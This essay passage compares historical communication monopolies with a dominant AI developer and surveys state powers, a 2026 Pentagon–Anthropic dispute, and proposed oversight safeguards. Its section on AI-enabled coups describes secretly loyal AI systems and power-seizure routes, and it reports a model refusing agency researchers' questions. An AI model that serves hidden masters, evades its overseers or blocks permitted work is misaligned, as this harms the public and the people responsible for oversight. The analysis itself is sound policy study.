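The company had much less control over what the books contained. Mary's charter gave its purpose as stopping "seditious and heretical books", and many historians have seen it as a bargain in which the printers got a monopoly and the Crown got a censor. Deazley doubts this because the Protestant Elizabeth confirmed the charter when she came to the throne without removing its promise to protect Catholic doctrine, which would be odd if she saw the company mainly as a censor.

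Elizabeth told a church commission to approve books before printing, but only about 50 of the 1,600 entries in the register from 1557 to 1571 record any official approval, though the share rose to 42% in the 1580s. The Crown relied more on treason laws and on proclamations against particular books. The historian Cyndia Clegg estimates that from 1603 to 1625, fewer than 1% of books led the authorities to try to suppress them or punish the people behind them. That figure leaves out books people were too frightened to write. There may have been many, since a 1581 law set the death penalty for printing a seditious attack on the queen.

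The Licensing Act of 1662 restored a stricter system of approval before printing. Deazley (2008) explains in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* that the company now shared the job of searching for illegal books with the king's messengers. Roger L'Estrange, who ran the system for the king, complained with some justification that the printers and booksellers who were supposed to help him were undermining it. Barnard writes in *The Cambridge History of the Book in Britain Volume 4* that company officials seized illegal books to sell them, and calls the period's censorship "usually ineffective".

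Readers could also buy books from abroad, which were cheaper and usually better printed. Dutch printers sold Bibles in England for less than English printers did, and officials couldn't stop the trade. The philosopher John Locke owned about 3,500 books, fewer than half of them produced by British printers. But Locke read Latin and French, and people who read only English had far fewer foreign books to choose from.

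The Licensing Act lapsed in 1695, when the House of Commons refused to renew it. Locke had complained to a friend in Parliament, Edward Clarke, about the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers", whose monopoly on classical authors led to badly printed books at excessive prices. The Commons gave much the same reasons for refusing, and Deazley concludes that these reasons had little to do with freedom of speech. The Commons also argued that the Act had failed and that the ordinary courts could punish seditious writers. After it lapsed, printers could set up in towns such as Birmingham and Chester, where the old rules had not allowed them.

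### Western Union and the Associated Press

By 1866 Western Union controlled more than 90% of the American telegraph business, according to *Rehearsal for Media Regulation* (Blondheim, 2004). Its partner was the Associated Press (AP), a group of regional newspaper associations led by the one in New York. The AP sent news by telegraph to papers across the country. Few Americans had heard of it, but almost everyone who could read saw its reports daily.

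Revolutions in Communication's *Three monopolies that built the telegraph* describes an exclusive contract between Western Union and the Associated Press (AP). Western Union charged the AP much less than any competitor would have paid, and in return the AP shielded Western Union from criticism in the press.

This made it hard to start another news service. Suppose, for example, that telegraphing the news from Washington costs $1,000 a day, and the AP divides the bill among 100 newspapers, so each pays $10. A new service with ten newspapers would have to charge each $100 at the same rates, or $200 if Western Union charged it double. At the double rate, it would need 200 newspapers to match the AP's price, but few would join while membership cost so much more.

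The most serious accusation against the two companies concerns the 1876 presidential election between the Republican Rutherford Hayes and the Democrat Samuel Tilden. The result depended on disputed votes in a few states. Lasar (2011) writes that Western Union secretly gave leading Democrats' telegrams to the AP's general agent, who told Hayes's campaign what was in them and advised it how to respond. Western Union insisted at the time that it kept all messages private. Lasar also accuses the AP of publishing constant propaganda for Hayes.

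The evidence for biased reporting is fairly good. According to Blevins's notes on the book, Blondheim's *News Over the Wires* also describes the AP's coverage as extremely biased towards Hayes. The evidence for the story about the telegrams is weaker. Lasar calls the AP's agent Henry Nash Smith, while an account posted on WordHelp names the AP's political operator as William Henry Smith, a close friend of Hayes. The story could be true even if Lasar got the name wrong, but a retelling that misnames its main character is weak evidence for something that happened in secret.

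Telegrams later leaked from Western Union's files. American Heritage reports that they showed Democrats had tried to bribe the state boards that decided which votes to count. Republicans had also sent men south with bags of money. The leak shows that private messages could get out and do political damage. That makes the accusation that someone passed them to Hayes in 1876 more plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone did.

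Even if the whole story is true, it is hard to say that the AP decided the election. Hayes lost the national popular vote despite the AP's support. He won because the disputed states went his way, including Florida, which he carried by 45 votes according to American Heritage. With a margin that small, almost anything could have changed the result. Tilden's supporters also noticed the bias and nicknamed the AP the "Hayessociated Press".

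Wang found that in the 1840s, before either monopoly existed, telegraphed news from Washington made people more likely to take part in politics, but found little evidence that it changed how many voted for each party. The study measured the effect of more news rather than biased news, so it can't show how the AP affected voters in 1876.

People who disliked Western Union had poor alternatives. A politician could send a letter, but it might take days, while a telegram took minutes. Readers could buy a newspaper that supported Tilden, though it might still depend on the AP for news from other cities.

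Congress debated what to do for a generation and passed a law in 1866. Wolff, in *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, calls the debate over it a bold response to a new kind of monopoly, but accepts that the Act had limited aims and is easy to dismiss as a weak compromise. The telephone probably did more to weaken Western Union. In 1879 Western Union signed a contract with the Bell telephone company that split the business between them, leaving telephones to Bell. Historians usually see this as the beginning of Western Union's decline and Bell's rise, according to *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (Hochfelder, 2011). The New York association lost its control of the news business to its partners in Chicago and dissolved in 1897, according to *The telegraphed dailies* (Times Higher Education).

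### AT&T and Bell Labs

AT&T grew out of the Bell telephone company. By 1956 it had 598,000 employees and controlled 98% of America's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its local telephone companies bought all their equipment from AT&T's own manufacturer, Western Electric, which based its products on research at Bell Labs. People called the whole group the Bell System.

Bell Labs developed the transistor, the solar cell and the laser, along with information theory, the mathematics behind modern communication. In 1950 its staff included four future Nobel laureates in physics. When AT&T set up the laboratory in 1925, nobody knew which branch of science would help with telephones, so the company paid for basic research in many of them. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) explains that AT&T expected the work to lead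 eventually to products for some part of its huge business. As a monopoly, it could wait for results because its customers couldn't leave.

A federal investigation in 1934 found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of them. A laboratory that studies everything from metals to psychology will discover things a telephone company has no use for, so the unused patents don't prove that Bell was suppressing inventions. But a patent is a legal right to stop others from using an invention, so Bell could refuse to license even the ideas it had no plans to use.

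In 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric. It accused Bell of shutting other companies out of the market for telephone equipment, partly by refusing to license patents. It also said Bell had withheld basic patents on the vacuum tube, which telegraph companies needed to compete with the telephone. The Defense Department considered Bell vital to national security and lobbied hard against breaking it up.

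The two sides settled in 1956 with an agreement called a consent decree. Bell avoided being broken up, but it had to stay out of every industry except telecommunications and let anyone use its existing patents for free. This made 7,820 patents free to use, or 1.3% of those in force in the United States. More than half had their main use outside telecommunications, partly because Bell had worked on military technology during the Second World War.

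The 1956 decree was close to a natural experiment on what happens when a dominant company has to share its inventions. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so the published version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues (2020), compared how often later patents cited Bell's patents and matched patents from other companies. If citations to both groups would otherwise have followed the same path, any extra rise for Bell's patents after 1956 was probably due to the decree.

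The 2017 working paper estimated that other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose by 17% in the first five years, or about 1,000 extra citations. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, old companies. Large companies could more easily negotiate licences before the decree, so free patents made less difference to them.

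All of the increase came from outside telecommunications, where the 2020 version confirms that the gain lasted. The right to use an invention was worth little where Bell also controlled the customers. A start-up that used Bell's patents to design a better telephone would have had almost nobody to sell to, because Bell's local companies bought only from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones to their lines. A start-up that used the transistor patents to make hearing aids wouldn't have had this problem, because Bell didn't control that market.

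Watzinger and colleagues checked whether inventors had just switched from citing other patents to citing Bell's, and found that this didn't explain the rise. The study covers only one company, and citations are a rough measure of innovation because a trivial patent counts as much as a brilliant one. But the number of new patents also grew by 25% more in fields where Bell had to share its patents than in similar fields, again in the first five years.

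Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, thought the lawsuit had let America's semiconductor industry "really get started". He linked Bell's generous licensing to people leaving Bell Labs for new companies. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, left to start a company in Palo Alto, and Moore traced the growth of Silicon Valley to moves like this. His account is one man's recollection, but it is firsthand and fits the finding that new and small companies gained the most.

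Bell built less on its own patents after the decree, but this decline was smaller than the increase at other companies. It also moved its research towards telecommunications, the only business still open to it. The working paper suggests that Bell's research didn't fall further because regulators already limited its profits to a set return on its investment. An unregulated AI developer that had to give away its discoveries might cut its research much more.

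The telephone monopoly itself lasted until 1984, when AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle another government lawsuit.

### Google Search

Google's control of search depends partly on being the default search engine, and it pays Apple and other companies billions of dollars a year for that position. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that these deals had illegally blocked competition. Google still says Apple chose the better product and could promote other search engines at any time, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026).

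Switching to another search engine is free and takes a few seconds, so Google's users can leave much more easily than Western Union's customers could. Google argues that there is no evidence its users would have chosen a rival without the deals. Even if that is true, the deals could still harm competition, because a search engine improves by learning which results people click on. If nearly everyone starts with Google, a new engine gets few clicks to learn from and stays worse, which gives people a good reason not to switch.

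In 2025, Mehta ordered remedies meant to break this cycle. Google has to give competitors some of its search data, including data on user behavior, and supply them with its search results. It can't make exclusive deals, but it can still pay to be an option on iPhones. The government also asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he declined.

AI barely featured in the original trial but had a large influence on the remedies. By 2025 Mehta saw chatbots as serious potential competitors to Google, which made him more cautious about strong measures. Mediafax's *Google contestă hotărârea unei instanțe din SUA privind monopolul în domeniul căutărilor* reports that his order might give AI companies such as OpenAI some of Google's data. Google objects that chatbots didn't exist in the period the lawsuit covered and that their makers are doing extremely well without its help.

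If, as Google argues, AI companies can attract hundreds of millions of users without its data, its hold on search was less secure than it looked. But Google is also a leading AI developer. Koenig (2026), in *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ*, reports that several rivals and academics think the "relatively modest remedies" leave Google able to dominate both search and AI.

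The remedies took effect in February 2026, but by late May Google hadn't had to hand over any data because nobody had settled the details. In November, the technical committee overseeing the remedies told the court that Google could supply search results to AI companies while preventing "grounding" (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). Grounding means having a chatbot base its answers on search results, which is one of the main reasons an AI company would want them.

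Google is appealing against both the ruling and the remedies. The government is also appealing because it wants the court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July. The states that joined the case say Google otherwise remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of its past conduct (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

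A judge in a separate case over Google's advertising technology also chose rules of conduct in September 2026 and refused to order a sale, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Google, like Bell in 1956, has stayed whole, and the courts are relying on its rivals to use what it must share.

### Belief, entry and invention

These companies controlled a channel of communication but had surprisingly little influence on what people believed. English readers bought banned books, sometimes from the officials who had seized them, and Democrats mocked the AP. This was partly because the product was public. Everyone who read an AP report in 1876 saw the same words, so opponents could point out its bias. People can't as easily compare the private answers they get from an AI assistant, so this history offers limited reassurance about AI.

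The companies had much more control over who could compete with them. A printer in Birmingham, a new telegraph news service and a maker of better telephones all either needed the dominant company's permission to reach customers or couldn't afford its terms. Most readers and callers would never have noticed, because they were never offered the newspapers and telephones that had been shut out.

Bell is the closest match for an AI developer that sets the research agenda for everyone else. It's also the best evidence that such a company can be very good at research. Its invention of the transistor is evidence against the view that a private monopoly on research must be wasteful. But small companies did much more with Bell's patents once they were free to use them, which is a reason not to leave such a monopoly alone. Bell's managers may have been excellent at choosing what to study and still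 have missed many uses for what they found, especially in industries they knew nothing about.

Bell also had limited control over research. It employed about 2,000 scientists and engineers, roughly 1% of the country's total, so anyone whose idea it rejected could take it to many other places. An AI developer whose chips could do the work of millions of researchers would have a much larger share of the country's research capacity.

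Bell's scientists could leave, too. Shockley took his knowledge of the transistor to California, and some of the people he hired, including Moore, later founded their own companies. An AI system doing research in a company's data centre can't leave to start a competitor.

Sharing Bell's inventions was also fairly simple, because a patent has to describe the invention publicly. Other companies already knew how the transistor worked and mainly needed permission to use it. An AI developer can keep its methods secret, so a court that wanted others to benefit would have to make the developer disclose its methods as well as permit their use. Those methods might also go out of date much faster. AI models can fall behind within months, while the transistor was still near the start of its commercial life in 1956, when it was nine years old.

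None of these companies sold a product that could improve itself or do its customers' work, but an AI developer might. People still had to write the books that presses printed and design each new telephone. AT&T connected calls for banks and newspapers, but it couldn't use its network to run either business. Google's search engine comes a little closer because it can answer some questions itself instead of sending people to other websites, but it still needs people to write most of what it finds.

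## Could a government stop such a company?

Governments eventually took power away from most of the companies in these histories, but often only after decades. The home government of a dominant AI developer would have the same powers and some newer ones. But it would have to notice the danger in time and manage without the company's AI while it acted.

### What a state can do

For now, the US federal government is much bigger than such a company. It collects about $5 trillion a year, roughly seventy times OpenAI's revenue. Congress could tax a developer heavily, but the developer would keep part of its profit and still decide who gets its best system.

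Courts can order a company to sell a business or share what it knows, but the government usually has to prove its case first. The US government sued Google over search in October 2020, and the appeals court won't hear arguments until January 2027. A legislature could shift the burden by requiring a licence to train or use the most capable systems. The developer would then have to satisfy officials before going ahead, so a slow decision would delay the developer instead of the government.

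AI also needs buildings, electricity and chips. A large data centre can use as much power as a city, so nobody can hide it or move it quickly. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so a government with authority over those three could cut off many developers without entering a laboratory. Computers in space would be harder to reach. In November the Federal Communications Commission allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites for computing in orbit, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Clinton Official Warns Trump Could Concentrate Power Among Tech Billionaires* (2026). But SpaceX needed that permission, and it will still need launch sites and ground stations.

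In an emergency, a government can act first and leave the company to sue. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew every few years, lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other customers. The US government can also take a frontier model off the market at short notice, as it did in June 2026 with an order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

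A government can also take over the company. President Wilson took control of the American railways in December 1917 under a wartime law, and the government ran them until 1920. In April 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills without such a law, and the Supreme Court stopped him within two months. So a president who wanted to nationalise an AI developer outright would probably need Congress to authorise it. The company has no army, so if it refused to obey a lawful order, police or soldiers could enter its data centres.

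A government that took over an AI developer might find it harder to run than a railway. Railway workers kept the trains running after nationalization, but AI researchers might resign. If AI had already replaced the researchers, the new managers would instead have to work out whose instructions the AI really followed.

Foreign governments have far fewer options. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 because of a decision in Washington, customers in every country lost access. Foreign governments can fine the developer, ban its products or buy from somebody else, but they can't seize a data centre in Texas. Most of the world would depend on the developer's home government to stop the company, and that government might not act in other countries' interests.

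### What could make those powers useless

Officials can't stop something they don't know about. American developers don't have to show officials how good their unreleased systems are (see the discussion of internal deployment), and a company far ahead would have good reasons to keep quiet.

Governments are also slow. Rose Hadshar, whom Qureshi quotes, doubts that checks and balances which evolved over centuries "to work at human speeds" will carry over to AI. If research ran ten times faster than today, about sixty years of progress at today's pace would happen during a court case as long as the one against Google. Governments could use AI to speed up their own work, but only if someone was willing to sell them a good enough system.

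That makes dependence the most serious weakness. Suppose a finance ministry uses the leading developer's AI to find flaws in its computers before hackers do. If the next-best system finds 95 of every 100 flaws that the leader's finds, the ministry can credibly threaten to switch. If it finds only 30, switching would leave the other 70 open to hackers, and officials would realize this without the company having to threaten them. Cotra fears this kind of dependence on a larger scale.

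Officials might also be unwilling to act. David Rothkopf, a former Clinton administration official, argued in December that President Trump's closeness to technology billionaires could weaken independent oversight. He pointed to the SpaceX decision and another that helped Elon Musk's Neuralink. IBTimes UK notes that neither decision shows improper favour, and Rothkopf is a critic of the president. Still, a developer that wanted to avoid control would find it easier to persuade a friendly administration than to defeat a hostile one.

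### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best evidence on what happens when an AI developer defies its government comes from 2026. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's Claude in military operations since 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

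In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

The next day, President Trump posted an order in response for federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* finds these posts hard to reconcile with Hegseth's statement in the same announcement that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. The department evidently couldn't replace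 Claude immediately.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that let the department exclude suppliers whose products might endanger its systems. Three days later, the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic challenged the two declarations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first on 26 March while the case continued, and the government appealed a week later, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). She blocked it permanently on 27 August. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim", and *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin called the designation "unlawful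 retaliation". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but objected to the government using its disagreement with Anthropic to attack the rest of the company's business.

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where it challenged the second declaration, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. The same judges upheld the declaration two to one on 25 September.

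The courts reached different results partly because the laws differ. The California court applied a law about the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, while the 2018 law covers "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The majority in Washington decided that a supplier could be a risk under the 2018 law without intending harm. It also excused the department's failure to give the notice the law requires as a harmless error. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law required bad intent too.

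According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

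A department spokesperson has since told MeriTalk that the department no longer uses Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former head of the CIA, supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

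Two days later, the court still hadn't decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who was stronger?

The government was stronger in this dispute. It removed Anthropic, a leading developer, from the military's systems within months, and the courts let it. But it couldn't make Anthropic accept the contract. Even without the contract, Anthropic's revenue passed $65 billion a year in July, in the middle of the dispute.

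Hegseth's ban on contractors was probably the most dangerous measure for Anthropic, and only Lin's court ruling stopped it. Anthropic runs its models largely on computers owned by Amazon and Google, which also sell to the military. If the ban had forced them to choose between Anthropic and the military, Anthropic might have lost the chips it needs to operate. A government that could enforce such a ban could cripple almost any developer.

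The Pentagon could risk a dispute with Anthropic because other companies sold systems of similar quality. Anthropic set terms the department disliked, but it didn't govern the department by the earlier four-part test, because the department had a tolerable outside option. If Claude had been years ahead of everything else, removing it might have put soldiers at a disadvantage against an enemy with better AI. The dispute, which Stead and Hobbs call a "warning shot", is therefore good evidence about a company with close rivals but much weaker evidence about the kind of company the five steps describe.

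Delay helps the company when a government has to sue it, as in the Google case, but helps the government, or at least the president, when the government can act first. The president and Hegseth acted one day after Anthropic's refusal, while Anthropic waited 27 days for its first protection from a court and was still in litigation almost nine months later. If research were ten times faster, those nine months would cover more than seven years of progress at today's pace.

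The government has a reasonable case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, is a think tank close to President Trump, but the worry isn't partisan, and Cotra has a similar one. Anthropic's two restrictions may be good, but voters didn't choose them, and the next company's might be worse.

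The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives every AI supplier a reason to train models that never refuse the government. Such models would reduce companies' power over the state, but they would also remove one possible barrier to an official using AI against the public. Anthropic, for example, had refused to help with mass surveillance of Americans.

### The FTC inquiry and the White House Accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI developers. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that the agency can investigate unfair or deceptive practices and hadn't said whether it had found any. In October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic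 and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency reportedly plans to question the companies' top executives.

Subpoenas are useful because they let the government obtain documents a company hasn't published, which the company can't lawfully withhold if the subpoena is valid. The FTC still has to know what to ask for, and its new inquiry concerns harm to consumers. A developer that quietly used its best model to overtake its customers' businesses might never deceive a consumer. The FTC can also enforce competition law, and in 2024 it studied the partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, but the new inquiry has a different purpose.

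Technology leaders signed a self-regulatory agreement at the White House the day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, according to Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026). The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the agreement covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. A dominant developer could therefore break its promises once it no longer needed the government's goodwill.

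Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, and the head of the FTC belongs to a White House AI task force that Engadget considers more interested in American leadership than in regulation. But a developer that won over the White House would still face other authorities. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the day before the FTC's subpoenas became public. Voters may also push for more regulation. In a poll cited by CBS News, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control.

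### Could a company seize power anyway?

Everything so far assumes that the company obeys the law, or at least that the state can still enforce it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what might happen if it couldn't. It argues that AI far more capable than today's could let a few people take control of a state, even a long-established democracy.

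One argument is that a coup has always needed many people's help, and most people refuse, but AI could replace those people in three ways. Leaders could staff the army or the civil service with AI systems that obey only them. A developer could build systems that seem to serve the public but secretly serve its chief executive. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at strategy, persuasion and weapons research, leaving nobody else with the means to resist.

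The first route suits a head of state best, because presidents and generals already command armies. The head of a company would more likely use the second, because the company trains the systems that the state later buys. Exclusive access could help either. Davidson and colleagues think one dominant developer would significantly raise the risk, but they don't think several equal companies would remove it.

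All this depends on capabilities that don't exist and on governments putting AI in charge of important institutions without adequate checks. Forethought accepts that militaries are usually cautious about new equipment, but expects that competition with other countries could hurry them. It also says that some protections are hard for one leader to remove, which is a reason to put them in place early.

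*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), which first appeared in Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. Routes through the leader of an AI company make up about 8%. The summary doesn't make clear whether that 8% includes cases in which a company's leader works with a head of government.

According to nonplus, the company figure is low mainly because a government would notice a company gaining too much power and could act against it. The Pentagon dispute supports the claim that a government could act, at least while it has other suppliers. It is more doubtful that a government would notice. The public learned about Anthropic's Model 2 because the company chose to disclose it, and a company planning to take power wouldn't disclose such a model.

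These are one person's estimates, and the author says they combine gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings. They apply only if superintelligence arrives this century and AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Someone who gives a 60% chance to both conditions holding would get about 14% overall and 5% for company leaders, not counting any risk if either condition fails. The figures are more useful for comparing routes than for deciding how worried to be.

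### Is the government the greater danger?

On those estimates, most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are a democracy's elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company and an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI.

Such an alliance would be more dangerous than either party alone. The company's main obstacle is that the government can stop it, and the leader's is that too few people will go along with a seizure of power. Each could remove the other's obstacle. The executive branch, which usually acts fastest against a company, would be helping it instead. Stopping it would be left to courts, legislators and voters, who act more slowly.

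Nationalisation could have a similar result without any plot. If the government seized the leading developer to stop its owner from becoming too powerful, the president would gain control of the same system, much as Linch suggested in reply to Cotra. Merging several developers into one national project would be worse, because it would eliminate the rivals whose products let the Pentagon drop Claude. In a country where elections still work, a publicly owned developer would at least answer to voters, unlike a private owner.

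Dean Ball, who runs a team at OpenAI that studies the political effects of AI, worries about whether elections would keep working. In September 2026 he wrote that political power has always rested on labour. Rulers needed soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to pay taxes, and all of them could refuse. AI could replace the soldiers and officials, and data centres could supply the revenue. People might still vote, but a government that no longer needed their labour or taxes would have less reason to listen to them.

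Americans' income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so mass unemployment would currently be a disaster for the government as well as for the unemployed. If most of the revenue came from AI companies instead, the government could keep it even if most people lost their jobs.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare this to the "resource curse" in some countries that live off oil. A ruler who gets his money from oil doesn't need educated, healthy citizens to tax, so he can neglect schools and hospitals and spend the money on his supporters. They expect AI to similarly weaken the incentive for states and companies to invest in people. United Fruit's hospitals illustrate the incentive they fear losing.

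Oil is an imperfect comparison, because political scientists disagree about how strong the resource curse is and oil states still need people for most other work. A government that lived off AI taxes would also depend heavily on a few companies, which could then bargain over far more than their taxes. The government might take over the companies to escape that dependence, or it might end up doing what they wanted. In either case, the public could lose the bargaining power that Ball's argument is about.

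Ball would balance powers against each other rather than spread them as widely as possible, because he also worries about individuals who could use AI to kill thousands. He says that no company or small group of companies should control the economy. Ball works for one of the companies best placed to gain such control, though he says his views are his own. His principle is sensible but leaves the hardest problem unsolved, because a state strong enough to restrain the leading developer may also be able to take its place.

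Norway offers some encouragement. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has used much of the money to build a public fund that elected politicians oversee. The equivalent for AI would be to decide first who can inspect, restrain and replace the developer and the president, while both still need other people's cooperation.

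## What safeguards have been proposed, and what would they cost?

Governments would have little time to write new rules once an intelligence explosion had started. Chan and colleagues therefore want them to prepare the rules now and bring them into force when evidence shows they are needed. Companies hold most of that evidence, so nearly every safeguard depends on outsiders being able to see what a developer is running and how fast it is improving.

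### Seeing inside the company

Chan and colleagues suggest requiring frontier developers to report regularly to governments and independent auditors. The reports could cover AI's share of the research, how quickly software efficiency is growing, and how the company divides its research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Economists need that breakdown to improve their rough estimates of r, the returns to research effort. Companies could also have to explain how they decide to use an internal system more widely, and report what goes wrong.

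Reports don't stop anything by themselves, but they can warn a regulator that a short lead has become worth much more than before.

Current laws require much less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to describe how they assess the catastrophic risks of using models internally. Kwon and Casper note that these include the risk of a model getting around its human overseers. Developers must publish the description, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that they can redact parts to protect trade secrets. In California, developers must also send confidential summaries every quarter or on "another reasonable schedule," according to a California Legislature analysis.

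New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both shorten this to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York also makes developers register every two years, so officials know whom to ask. California has no register but protects some employees who report dangers. Another analysis by the California Legislature lists late amendments that weakened the state's law, including the removal of contractors from that protection and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than eight minutes of revenue for OpenAI.

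The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts a system into service "for own use". In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Kwon and Casper take this to include internal use. They also consider opposing arguments based on the Act's exemptions for research. A developer might claim that a system that does AI research exists only for research. Kwon and Casper think this claim fails if the research is meant to produce a commercial model, but the limits of the exemptions remain untested. The EU's code of practice does make developers report serious incidents involving models they never release.

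A company can write a misleading report, so Chan and colleagues also suggest putting independent examiners inside some developers. American nuclear regulators already keep inspectors at power plants. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to something similar in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Both promises are voluntary, and a company that wanted to hide a system would have a strong reason to withdraw its promise.

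Examiners also need the power to act on what they find. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse concluded that Fed supervisors had noticed many of the bank's problems but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough. AI companies worry that an examiner who understands their methods might pass them to a rival. A leak to another American company would at least narrow the leader's advantage, but one to a hostile government or a criminal group could be disastrous.

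### Selling whatever the company uses

Cotra proposes requiring a developer to offer for sale any model it uses internally. This would block step 3 of the argument, exclusive access, because rivals, auditors and armies could buy the same system that the leader's staff use.

The main objection to this rule is that some models are dangerous to sell. In April 2026, Anthropic would have had to either sell Mythos Preview to everyone, including criminals looking for security flaws, or stop its own staff from using it. Losing internal use would give a developer a strong reason to work on making the model safe enough to sell, but the developer would also be unable to use the model to defend itself.

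A softer rule would let the developer sell a version with safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Deciding which skills the safeguards can remove would be difficult. Anthropic treated help with building frontier models as dangerous and gave customers a weaker model for that work. If the rule allowed this, the leading developer could keep its advantage in the skill that matters most to self-improvement.

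The rule would also have to cover price and quantity. Otherwise, a developer could comply while charging $1 million per question, or while serving ten customers and running a million copies for itself. To prevent this, a regulator would need to set prices and reserve chips for outsiders, much as regulators do with gas and electricity.

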